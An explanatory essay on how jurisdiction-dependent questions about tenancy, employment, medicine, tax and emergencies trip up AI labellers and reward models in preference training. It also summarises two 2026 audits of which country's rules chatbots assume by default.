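# Legal, medical, tax and financial questions whose correct answer depends on jurisdiction, and how AI labellers grade them

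## How graded answers train a language model

Many everyday questions about law, medicine, tax and money are jurisdiction-dependent: they have a definite right answer in each jurisdiction, but that answer varies between jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is the country, state, province or city whose rules or official guidance apply to a person's situation. The answers vary because legislatures, health authorities and tax offices write rules only for their own territory. People put these questions to AI assistants, and the companies that build the assistants train them partly on grades from other language models. A grader that assumes the wrong jurisdiction will give good answers low grades and bad answers high grades.

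The question "How long can my landlord keep my deposit after I move out?" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to answer it, in this case where the tenant lives. An assistant might produce two confident answers. One gives the landlord 21 days from the day the tenant leaves, which is right in California, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The other gives ten days from the day the landlord and tenant agree on the amount to be returned, which is right in England, according to the British government's page *Tenancy deposit protection*. For a tenant in Leeds, the 21-day answer is a wrong-jurisdiction answer, which is one that is true under some jurisdiction's rules but not under hers.

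### From two answers to a trained assistant

A developer first trains a model to predict text and then to imitate examples of helpful replies. The two deposit answers matter in the next stage, when the developer trains the model on feedback.

The developer's software sends the same prompt to the model twice. The two replies usually differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A labeller reads both and records which is better. Some labellers also record how much better it is. Those who worked on Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser before training on it. The prompt, the two replies and the verdict together make a preference pair.

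A preference pair records which answer the labeller preferred, but not whether they chose it for its facts, its clarity or its tone. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The labeller only found it better than the alternative, and both answers may be wrong or both right.

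Next, the developer fits a reward model to many of these pairs. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting adjusts the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher than the other. The developer can then use it to score answers that no labeller has read.

In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Neither method includes a check against the California Civil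 Code beyond any the labeller made.

The usual reason for relying on comparisons is that people and models can often recognise a good answer long before they could write one. This holds for poems and many explanations, but not for the deposit question, because nothing in the two well-formed answers shows the labeller which is right for the person who asked.

### Why language models took over much of the labelling

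The first labellers were people, who are slow and expensive to hire. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor might cost about $500,000 and deliver its batches over six weeks, and the developer will probably throw out much of the early batches. An AI labeller, a language model that scores or compares answers to produce training labels, can start the same afternoon.

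Besides a low price, AI labelling needed models of roughly GPT-4's ability, according to Lambert, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to supervise anything.

In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-made preference labels. The company wrote a list of principles, covering such things as whether an answer was truthful or encouraged violence, and gave a model some of them with a prompt and two answers marked A and B. Whichever letter the model gave the higher probability became the label. The paper also coined the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". In 2023 Lee and colleagues reported that AI feedback could fully replace human feedback, especially on chat tasks. Later studies, however, found that the best approach was to send most comparisons to a model and the hard ones to people.

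AI feedback is now "the default", according to Lambert, and the companies' own documents support him as far as they go. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces training data for future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks a program cannot check, it dropped the conventional reward model and had the model under training judge answers as well as write them, with only a small set of human annotations. Shan and Shao find similar criteria-based grading in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though they warn that developers document these practices only in part. Leading companies still use human labels and guard them as a competitive advantage, but Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

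A rule of thumb in the field is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. This difference matters for questions whose answers depend on jurisdiction. If a hundred people from several countries graded the two deposit answers, they would probably split, and the data would show their disagreement. One model grading a hundred such pairs may apply the same assumption to all of them, and its labels will look consistent even if that assumption is wrong. The rule is folklore rather than a measurement (Lambert himself calls it colloquial), and human labellers hired in a single country could share an assumption too. But it is a reason to look for errors that are all in the same direction.

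### Rubrics and reference answers

Besides picking the better of two answers, AI labellers increasingly score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles, such as engaging language. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a common version in which the labeller gives each criterion a one or a zero. A weighted sum of these scores can then serve as the reward.

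Language models often write the rubrics too, with a new one for each prompt. One set of instructions that Lambert reproduces calls for seven to twenty items, with positive weights for essential facts and negative weights for common mistakes. The instructions printed in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) call for pass-or-fail criteria that are tied to what the user asked and objective wherever possible. This advice is sensible for most prompts, but it is hard to follow for the deposit question because the user left out the fact that an objective check would need.

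The labeller must go through the criteria again for every new answer the assistant produces in training, but the cost can be small. In an experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), which used 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, the judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the cost further by using a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They used it to train another model on science questions, and that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge raised the score only to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much judging time. Because the questions were about science, this result is not evidence that so small a judge knows the tenancy law of more than a few places.

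A reference answer is a stored answer that the developer treats as correct and checks other answers against. In mathematics, a simple program can do this check. In other subjects, an AI labeller may compare the two texts, or the rubric may include the reference answer. Shan and Shao describe a system, EvoLM, whose rubrics changed during training from vague criteria such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific ones that gave the answer, 144, and how to derive it. This is an improvement for a geometry problem. If the rubric for the deposit question became specific in the same way, a criterion might be "States that the landlord has 21 days", and every answer that is correct for England would fail it.

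### Why factual questions look like the safe case

Most of the worry about training on preferences concerns questions on which people differ. Lambert makes the usual distinction in *Lecture 8*: "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." Which poem is better, or which tone is kinder, depends on who is judging. In mathematics, where a solution is either correct or incorrect, a developer can build preference pairs automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. By this distinction, factual questions should be easy for an AI labeller to grade, because each has a right answer that the labeller knows or can look up and that doesn't depend on anyone's culture.

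Shan and Shao make a version of this assumption when they discuss training in several languages. They propose that rubrics should separate what is "language-agnostic", such as factual accuracy, from what varies with the language, such as the right degree of formality. Taken literally, this is correct, because the deadline in California is still 21 days when the deposit question is translated into Japanese. But a tenant in Los Angeles and a tenant in Leeds can type exactly the same English sentence and need different facts. A rubric that adjusted formality to the language and held the facts fixed would accept a wrong answer for one of them. The proposal also lets a rubric depend on the user's social and cultural setting, so a developer who thought of jurisdiction could add it without much trouble.

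The safe case requires that the words of the question determine the answer, a premise that tends to go unstated. "What is the square root of 144?" meets that condition. The deposit question looks just as factual but does not meet it. Every jurisdiction with a rule on deposits has a definite answer, but that does not give the question as written a right answer.

*Location Not Found* (2026) studies questions whose correct answer depends on location. Its benchmark, LocQA, pairs questions that name no place with 2,156 location-specific answers, across 12 languages and 49 regions. The study calls the English versions of the questions "inherently ambiguous". LocQA can keep a correct answer for each region, but when a training set stores only one reference answer per question, whoever wrote that answer has picked a jurisdiction, knowingly or not.

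A labeller that noticed the gap might call the two deposit answers a tie, and some labelling forms allow that. Others use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the labeller has to pick a winner even when the question cannot be answered yet.

### Different answers without disagreement

This problem differs from cultural bias, where the complaint is that AI models favour the values of some societies over others. The two may well occur together, but they have different remedies.

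A tenant in Los Angeles and a tenant in Leeds can get different correct answers about when a landlord must return a deposit, without disagreeing about anything. California gives landlords 21 days, and England gives them ten days from the date the two sides agree on the amount. But neighbours in one building, under the same law, can still disagree about whether a landlord *should* be allowed to keep part of a deposit to cover unpaid rent. A rough test is therefore to add the jurisdiction to the question and see whether the disagreement goes away. If it does, the question depended on place. If informed people still disagree, some of the disagreement was about values, or about evidence that is unsettled everywhere.

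When labellers disagree because they hold different values, a developer has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Lambert points to social choice theory, the study of how to aggregate preferences, for help with this. It does not help with the deposit question, where a majority vote would mostly reflect where most of the labellers live. A more diverse panel might expose the problem but would not solve it, because the labellers would still be missing a fact about the user.

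Questions of fact and questions of value sometimes overlap. Rules reflect value judgements. A legislature that sets a deadline for deposits has weighed landlords' interests against tenants', and a health authority that recommends one scan over another may have weighed cost against benefit in a way that a neighbouring authority would reject. Someone who asks which rule applies to them is still asking a factual question. But "Is it reasonable for my landlord to take six weeks?" is partly about the law and partly about decent behaviour, and a labeller who knew the jurisdiction could settle only the legal part.

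## How correct answers differ from one jurisdiction to another

A labeller needs to know the date as well as the jurisdiction to grade even the purely legal part of a tenant's question. "21 days" is a correct answer to the deposit question for a flat in Los Angeles in 2026, but it may be wrong for another place or year.

Correct(*a*, *q*, *j*, *t*) means that answer *a* to question *q* is right under the rules of jurisdiction *j* at date *t*. A question is jurisdiction-dependent if some answer to it is correct in one jurisdiction and incorrect in another on the same date. A plain preference pair or a single stored reference answer has no field for *j* or *t*, so it records something closer to Correct(*a*, *q*), and the labeller has to decide what "correct" means when no jurisdiction or date is recorded.

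A "correct" label could mean that the answer is right somewhere. Then "21 days" and "ten days" both pass, which doesn't help a tenant in Leeds. It could mean that the answer is right everywhere, in which case both fail, along with every other definite answer. Or the labeller could judge answers by the rules of one place on one date, probably without writing down which. Those labels look clean, but they are wrong for anyone whose rules differ. They also go out of date without any visible sign, because the place and date aren't recorded.

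### Tenancy and employment

The deposit rules differ in what landlords must do as well as in their numbers. In California, the landlord must return the money or send an itemised statement of deductions within 21 days, with receipts if the deductions come to more than $125. If repairs are unfinished for a good reason, the landlord can send an estimate instead and, according to California Courts, has 14 days after the work is done to send the receipts.

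England's ten days run from the date the landlord and tenant agree how much of the deposit to return, so the English rule is not always quicker. If they argue for six weeks, the money can arrive 52 days after the tenant left and still meet the deadline. The landlord should also inspect the property and propose any deductions to the tenant within ten days of the tenancy ending, according to mydeposits' *How long does it take to get a tenancy deposit back*, guidance from one of the government-approved schemes. An answer that mentions "ten days" could therefore mean either period.

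In New South Wales the question rests on a false premise, because a state agency, NSW Fair Trading, holds the deposit (called a "bond") until the tenancy ends, as the Tenants' Union of NSW explains. The tenant can then claim it online without waiting for the landlord, who has up to 14 days to accept or dispute the claim. Once the landlord accepts, the money should arrive in two business days, according to the NSW Government's *Getting your bond back at the end of a tenancy*. The rules differ between states, so "Australia" would be too coarse a label. In Tasmania the owner must start a claim within three days of getting the keys back, and the tenant generally has to wait three days before starting one (*Claiming a rental bond*, from CBOS, the state's consumer regulator).

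In employment law, the correct answer to "Can my employer dismiss me without a good reason?" can be yes in one jurisdiction and no in another. In California either side can end the job at any time, and neither has to give notice unless they agreed otherwise, according to the California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Termination of Employment*. This is called "at-will" employment, and the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*, last updated in March 2025, describes every state except Montana as at-will. Employers still cannot fire people for an illegal reason, such as race or reporting unsafe practices. People with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job may have more protection.

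The at-will states also differ from one another. Many courts protect workers fired for reasons that violate public policy, such as refusing to commit perjury for an employer. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, most states that recognise this exception look only to their constitutions and statutes for the policy, while a minority also accept sources such as professional codes of ethics.

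In Great Britain, an employee with at least two years' service can currently claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, and the employer then has to show a fair reason. The Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces this requirement to six months from 1 January 2027, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*, which puts the number of employees with between six months' and two years' service at about 6.3 million. Until then, their position is closer to a Californian's than the phrase "unfair dismissal law" suggests, although the law protects them against discrimination from their first day.

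### Medicine

German doctors prescribe metamizole, also known as dipyrone, more than any other painkiller, at 280 million daily doses a year, according to Cascorbi and Baron's *Metamizole* (2026). American doctors cannot prescribe it as an approved medicine, and it left the US market in 1976, according to *Sagas* (2025), a note in the journal *Prescrire International*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred pharmacies from mixing it themselves under the usual exemption in its *List of Drug Products That Have Been Withdrawn or Removed* (1999).

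Both policies respond to the risk of agranulocytosis, a rare side effect of metamizole in which one group of white blood cells falls sharply, which can lead to fatal infections. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the evidence in 2024 at the request of the Finnish regulator, and its safety committee concluded that the benefits still outweigh the risks. EMA's *Metamizole-containing medicinal products* lists 18 EU countries that authorise the drug, including Germany, Spain and Poland, though the authorised uses vary from country to country. Finland's only metamizole product is no longer on the market.

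Competent regulators disagree about whether metamizole is worth the risk, which depends partly on how they weigh a rare death against pain relief. But whether a pharmacy can fill a prescription for it is a question of fact, and the answer depends on where the pharmacy is. A pharmacy in Berlin can fill one, but a pharmacy in Boston cannot.

The maximum dose of paracetamol differs between the United States and France. The FDA sets it at 4 g in 24 hours for anyone aged 12 or over. ANSM, the French medicines regulator, sets it at 3 g a day without a prescription, and at no more than 60 mg per kilogram of body weight. With a prescription, the French maximum rises to 4 g, according to UPSA (2025), a manufacturer. An answer of "4 g a day" therefore matches the general American limit but is a third too high for someone in France taking it without a prescription. Giving an American the French limit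 of 3 g matters less, because 3 g does not exceed the general limit in either country.

The maximum daily dose can also vary within a country. In France, ANSM's weight-based rule sets it at 2.7 g for a 45-kilogram adult. In the United States, the FDA has noted that the directions on some products give their own, different maximum.

### Tax, savings and emergencies

The British tax year ends on 5 April, the Australian one on 30 June, and the American one, for most individuals, on 31 December. A model that gives the wrong date may lead a user to miss a deadline, but the user can spot the error by looking the date up.

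Most countries tax people mainly because they live there, so a British citizen who settles in Spain and stops being resident in Britain generally owes British tax only on income from Britain. The United States also taxes citizens who live abroad on their worldwide income. Credits and exclusions often reduce their US tax bill to zero, but they may still have to file a return. An answer saying that people stop paying tax at home once they are no longer resident is therefore roughly right for a Briton in Spain but badly wrong for an American there.

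Governments also insure bank deposits up to different limits. The American limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account ownership. EU countries protect €100,000 per depositor per bank, and Britain protects £120,000. Someone with 110,000 in the local currency at one bank would normally be fully covered in the United States or Britain, but would have €10,000 uninsured in the eurozone.

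Emergency numbers differ by country, and an answer that gives one is either right or wrong. The number is 911 in the United States, 999 or 112 in Britain, 000 in Australia and 111 in New Zealand. France has several. ANSM tells parents who suspect a paracetamol overdose to contact a poison centre or to call 15 for an ambulance, 18 for the fire service or 112 for any emergency.

Mobile phones make this less dangerous. Under the technical standards for mobile networks, a handset recognises 112 and 911 as emergency numbers and places an emergency call instead of dialling the digits. An American who calls 911 from a mobile in London will therefore usually reach the British operator. Whether a phone treats numbers such as 999 or 000 the same way abroad can depend on the SIM card and the local network, and landlines don't have this safeguard. A grader should still mark "call 911" as wrong for a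 user in London.

The table compares the examples. The last column names the source page for each row, with a date where there is one. A dash marks general knowledge for which no official page is cited here. Anyone building a set of reference answers should first confirm those rows with the relevant authority.

| Question | Answers by jurisdiction | Kind of difference | Page and date |
|---|---|---|---|
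| How long can my landlord keep my deposit? | California: 21 days from moving out. England: 10 days from agreement on the amount. New South Wales: the landlord does not hold it. | Another number; no equivalent rule | California Courts; *Tenancy deposit protection*; NSW Government |
| Can my employer dismiss me without a good reason? | California: yes. Montana: not after probation. Great Britain: not after two years' service, or six months from 1 January 2027. | Opposite permission | *Termination guidance for employers*, March 2025; UK government |
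| Can a pharmacy fill a prescription for metamizole? | Germany: yes. United States: no. | Opposite permission | EMA, November 2024; FDA, March 1999 |
| How much paracetamol can I take in a day without a prescription? | United States: 4 g. France: 3 g. | Another number | FDA; ANSM |
| When does the tax year end? | Britain: 5 April. Australia: 30 June. United States: 31 December for most people. | Another number | – |
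| Do I still owe tax at home on foreign income after moving abroad? | US citizens: they remain taxable. British citizens who become non-resident: generally not. | Opposite answer; no equivalent rule | – |
| How much of my bank deposit is insured? | United States: $250,000. Britain: £120,000. EU: €100,000. | Another number | – |
| What happens if I call 111? | New Zealand: the emergency services answer. Great Britain: a health line for non-emergencies answers. | Same word, other meaning | – |

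### What kind of difference it is

Where only a number changes, as with deposit insurance, a developer can repair the reference answer by storing one value per jurisdiction. It also helps to store what each number measures. For example, a landlord has 21 days to return a tenant's deposit in California and 10 in England, but the two periods start on different days. The penalties also apply to different conduct. A Californian landlord who keeps a deposit in bad faith may owe twice its amount in damages. An English landlord may owe up to three times the deposit for failing to put it in an approved scheme, a requirement with no counterpart in the Californian rule.

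When one jurisdiction permits what another prohibits, the correct answer is usually a plain yes in one and a plain no in the other, so a labeller that assumes the wrong jurisdiction will reject the correct answer outright rather than give it partial credit.

The same term can also name different legal concepts. In most of the United States, "wrongful termination" means dismissal for an illegal reason, as the US government's *Termination of employment* explains. Montana's wrongful-discharge statute also requires good cause for any dismissal after the probationary period, according to the MSU Extension Local Government Center's *What is The Montana Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act?* (2025). In Britain, "wrongful dismissal" normally means a breach of the employment contract, such as dismissal without proper notice, and is a separate claim from unfair dismissal. If a worker in each place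 asked "Was I wrongfully dismissed?" about identical facts, the question could have different correct answers. Wrong answers in these cases are hard to catch because they use the same terms as the question and so look on topic.

Some jurisdictions have no equivalent rule. If a tenant in Sydney asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit, a good answer has to explain that the landlord does not have the money and that the tenant can claim it directly. That answer fails if the rubric has the criterion "States the number of days the landlord has to return the deposit". An answer that invents a 14-day deadline might pass, because the New South Wales rules do give the landlord 14 days to respond to a claim.

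### Whose rules apply

The user's location is often the missing fact, but which jurisdiction governs depends on the kind of question. Suppose an American gives up her flat in Los Angeles, moves to Leeds and starts a job there. California's rules still govern the deposit on her old flat, because the flat is in California. If her new employer fires her, British law governs the dismissal. She may have to file tax returns in Britain as a resident and in the United States as a citizen, for tax years that end on different dates. If her flatmate collapses, she needs the British emergency number.

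The employment law that applies usually depends on where the employee works, and remote work has made that location less obvious. The National Law Review warns employers that a colleague who used to work in the same office may now be working from Montana, where they will need good cause to dismiss him. If they dismiss him without it, he can sue for up to four years of lost wages and benefits. A manager in a Texas office who asks an assistant "Do I need a reason to let someone go?" may seem to be asking about Texas law, but the answer under Texas law would be wrong for an employee working in Montana.

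Which scheme insures a bank deposit generally depends on where the bank is based, so the French scheme covers savers who use a French bank's branch in Germany. Rules on selling a medicine depend on where the pharmacy is, but the patient may take the medicine somewhere else. Moorman's *Dipyrone (Metamizole) Use in the United States* cites a Miami survey that found dipyrone in 28% of the Latino households it covered, decades after the drug left the American market. People generally buy it over the counter in Latin America. For someone in Miami who already has a box, "That drug is not available in the United States" is true but not very useful. She needs to know the warning signs of agranulocytosis, which don't vary by country.

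The rules of several jurisdictions can also apply at once. A resident of New York City pays federal, state and city income tax, so an answer that covers only the federal rate is incomplete. In American employment law, federal rules forbid discrimination, state law determines whether an employer needs cause to dismiss someone, and a union agreement may add further terms. Each EU country decides whether to authorise the drug metamizole, but a European Commission decision of November 2024 on the drug's warnings binds all of them.

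How narrowly the jurisdiction must be specified also depends on the question. People in Glasgow and Leeds come under the same unfair-dismissal law, which covers England, Scotland and Wales. But they need different answers about tenancy deposits. *Tenancy deposit protection* directs tenants in Scotland and Northern Ireland to separate schemes. "United Kingdom" would be too broad a label for either question.

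### When the rules change

British dismissal law shows how quickly a correct answer can become outdated. The government's Employment Rights Bill, published in October 2024, proposed to protect employees from unfair dismissal from their first day. Late in the process, defeats in the House of Lords forced the government to settle for protection after six months, according to DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act*. In May 2026 the government made the regulations that bring the six-month rule into force on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. A model's training data from 2024 and 2025 may well include many articles that confidently describe a day-one right that never became law.

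The compensation rules have also changed. DLA Piper gives the cap on the main award as 52 weeks' pay or £118,223, whichever is lower. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (June 2026) gives the second figure, which the government normally revises each April, as £123,543. From January there will be no cap. Faegre Drinker also expected the time limit for most tribunal claims to rise from three months to six on 1 October 2026, but the government's guidance on dismissal still gives it as three months minus a day. A labeller working in October 2026 could not tell from those two pages alone which time limit was in force.

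The correct answer often depends on the date of the event rather than the date of the question. For example, if two people each have 14 months' service, and one's job ends on 1 December 2026 and the other's on 1 February 2027, only the second can bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. If both ask an assistant about it later in February, in the same words, the correct answers are opposite, and a timestamp on the conversation would not show which one applies.

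A country can reverse a rule and later restore it, as Sweden did when it withdrew metamizole in 1975, reinstated it, and withdrew it for good in 1999. A new law may also change only part of an answer. England replaced its assured shorthold tenancies with assured periodic ones on 1 May 2026, but the ten-day deadline for deposits still applies, so an answer that mentions the old tenancy uses an outdated name but gives the right number of days. Medical advice can change while a drug's legal status stays the same. After the 2024 review, EMA stopped recommending routine blood counts for people on metamizole because it found no evidence that they catch agranulocytosis early. Britain's deposit insurance covered £85,000 until the limit rose on 1 December 2025, so our saver with £110,000 would have had £25,000 at risk a day earlier.

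### Questions that only look local

Some questions mention a place but have the same answer everywhere. The answer to "Is the Panadol I bought in Sydney the same as Tylenol?" is that both names refer to the drug called acetaminophen in the United States and paracetamol in most other countries, as the FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* explains. A labeller who marked that answer down for failing to ask where the user lives would be treating location as relevant when it isn't. Whether too much paracetamol damages the liver doesn't depend on jurisdiction either. The French and American regulators set different limits but give the same warning.

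The question "When does the British tax year end?" is about a local rule, but it specifies the jurisdiction, so the answer is 5 April wherever the user lives. An assistant that asked for her location would waste her time.

Other questions have answers that depend on jurisdiction even though they look universal. For example, pharmacology sets the outer bounds on how many paracetamol tablets someone can take, but a regulator decides the recommended maximum within them. One way to check for this is to imagine the same person in the same situation in another country, and ask whether a competent professional there would give different advice.

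Many real questions have some parts that depend on jurisdiction and others that don't. If a parent asks, "My son has swallowed a lot of paracetamol, what do I do?", the advice to get medical help at once is correct everywhere, but the right phone number depends on the country. A labeller could reasonably accept a reply that gives the urgent advice without a number, but should not accept one that confidently gives a number for the wrong country. Software meant to pick out jurisdiction-dependent questions cannot go by topic alone, because a single message about one drug can contain both kinds of question.

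## Which jurisdiction a model assumes when the question names none

When a jurisdiction-dependent question names no place, a model can ask where the user is, compare several countries, stay general or answer for one country, which is then its default jurisdiction. Two audits from 2026 measured these defaults, and their results seem to conflict at first. In one, models repeatedly gave American answers to questions in languages other than English, while in the other, models prompted in Chinese hardly ever answered for the United States.

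### The LocQA audit

LocQA, the benchmark used in *Location Not Found*, has 44 short questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into the benchmark's 12 languages and, for each language, listed the correct answers for countries where it has at least a million native speakers. Spanish has 20 countries, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. English has seven: Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. Because India and Nigeria are not included, the benchmark does not test how models answer English questions from people who live there.

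The researchers put the questions to 32 models without any instructions and collected one reply to each question in each language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which of the listed answers each reply offered as correct. When the researchers checked 80 of its judgements by hand, they agreed with 92%. Gemini had an easier task than a labeller that grades training data, because it was given the correct answer for every country.

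A simple count of American answers would be misleading, because some of them are also right elsewhere. A model that answers "21" to the drinking-age question in Indonesian gives the American figure, but 21 is also LocQA's answer for Indonesia. The study therefore subtracts the overlap. For each language other than English, it calculates

*US bias* = *P*(observed) − *P*(expected)

*P*(observed) is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the American answer. *P*(expected) is the fraction of the language's countries that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over the questions. A model's overall score is its average over the 11 languages.

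Suppose a model receives the question "What is the national emergency phone number?" in French. LocQA's French-speaking countries are Belgium, Canada, the Democratic Republic of Congo, France, Haiti, Mali and Switzerland. If Canada is the only one of the seven that uses 911, the expected value for this question is 1/7, or about 0.14. A reply of "911" contributes 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 to the bias score, and a reply of "112" contributes −0.14. A reply that correctly gives 112 for France and 911 for Canada also contributes 0.86, because it includes the American answer.

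### How often American answers appear

The American answer appeared in 50% of replies on average, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Some of this variation reflects how readily models gave a definite answer. In 18% of replies the judge found none of the listed answers, and models with more of these replies tended to have lower bias scores. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers left those replies out.

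Half of the replies contained the American answer, but far fewer assumed the United States. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which the study calls "intrusion". In its example, a model asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code reasonably replied that it depends on the location, and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.

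In another 8.7% of replies, the model gave the American answer where it was valid in only some of the countries that speak the language ("selection"). An example is "911" in reply to a question in Spanish, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain. In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one ("erasure"). One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date for the American constitution, 17 September 1787. Selection and erasure together make up about 15% of replies, which is a better estimate than 50% of how often a model answered by American rules when it should have considered another country's.

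The bias also varied by subject. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and country and 0.05 for those about law. The low score for law doesn't show that models handle legal questions well, because the category has just three questions, on jaywalking fines, paid holiday and pepper spray. Two of them are yes-or-no questions, so many countries share the American answer by coincidence. The expected overlap was 54%, so the bias score for law could not have exceeded 0.46 even if every reply had matched the American answer. Several questions that a lawyer would call legal, including those on the drinking age and parental leave, are in the state-and-country category, where the bias was highest.

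### Countries that share a language

When several countries share a language, LocQA also measures which of them the models favour. It divides each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the correct answers in the data. A ratio above 1 means that models gave that country's answers more often than they would if they treated the countries evenly, and a ratio below 1 means less often. Answers that several countries share count towards each of them.

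In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below. LocQA counts the United States as a Spanish-speaking country, so an American answer in Spanish is right for some users. In English, models favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali.

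Larger populations explain some of this. The logarithm of the number of speakers in a country accounts for 41% of the variation, and a country with ten times as many speakers as another scores about 0.19 higher. Population may also stand in for how much text a country puts online, which would also raise Spain's score relative to Bolivia's.

A model that follows this pattern can answer in the right language but for the wrong jurisdiction. For example, it might give a French-speaking user in Bamako the French rule instead of the Malian one. That answer would not raise the US-bias score unless the French and American answers matched.

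### Before and after tuning

*Location Not Found* also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with tuned versions of the same models. It used open models from six families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. A base model may not respond to a bare question with an answer, so each model first received three solved examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as "What is 2+2?"

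In every model family, the tuned models had a stronger US bias than the base models. Larger models also had a stronger US bias than smaller ones, before and after tuning. But within languages, tuned models tended to spread their answers more evenly among countries than base models did.

The researchers think both changes happen because tuned models list more answers per reply. The increase in answers correlated very strongly with the increase in US bias (*r* = 0.95). Its correlation with the more even treatment of countries was weaker and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.47, *p* = 0.146).

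This makes the increase in US bias hard to interpret. The formula counts any reply that includes the American answer, so a model that starts listing several countries will tend to score as more biased even if it assumes American rules less often. The researchers reply that the lists themselves are skewed, because the United States is the country that models keep adding. They are probably right, but including an unnecessary American dialling code is a much smaller fault than applying American law to a French tenant.

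LocQA's comparison also cannot show which part of tuning caused the gap between base and tuned models. The example replies, the preference labels or the reinforcement learning could each have produced it, so LocQA is not evidence that AI labellers cause the American default.

Studies of other habits have identified the training stage responsible by testing a model after each stage, but their findings differ on which stage matters. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. The share of prompts on which one answer made up more than 65% of 30 replies rose from 18% in the base model to 36% after training on example replies, 46% after preference training and 52% after the final reinforcement learning.

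*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options in a larger OLMo model. The bias barely changed during training on example replies, then jumped during preference training. It did not jump in a sister model trained in the same stages, but with preference data about reasoning rather than chat. *Value Drifts* (2025), which studied stances on topics such as immigration, found instead that training on example replies set a model's values and that preference training changed them little.

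None of these experiments concerns jurisdiction. But LocQA already includes OLMo 3, whose developer has published a copy of the model from each training stage, so it would be fairly easy to repeat LocQA's comparison at each stage.

### The English and Chinese audit

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on legal and administrative topics, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". None of the prompts names a country. They gave the prompts, in English and Mandarin Chinese, to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers.

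The researchers ran each prompt under three conditions. In the first, they added no system prompt (an instruction that a developer places before the user's message). In the second, they used a system prompt to tell the model to be helpful, direct and concise. In the third, they used one to tell the model to give only its "single best response". This produced 2,520 replies.

A bilingual annotator read every reply, without knowing which model had written it, and recorded which country's rules it mainly described, or marked it as general or covering several countries. A second person recoded 150 replies and agreed with the first on 83% of them. Wang and Suresh didn't use a language model to code the replies because its own default jurisdiction might have affected the results.

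The table pools the results for all seven models. Wang and Suresh give most of their rates separately for American and Chinese models, and the pooled figures are averages of those rates, weighted by the number of replies.

| System prompt | Language of prompt | United States | China | Another jurisdiction | No single jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
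| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

When not told to give a single answer, models avoided choosing a country in more than 70% of their replies to English prompts. When told to give one, the share of replies that described American rules tripled to 74.5%. The instruction made little difference in Chinese, where the share that described China's rules rose from about half to 53.3%.

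The topics may partly explain why 16% of English replies described another jurisdiction. One prompt, for example, is about value-added tax, which the United States does not levy nationally.

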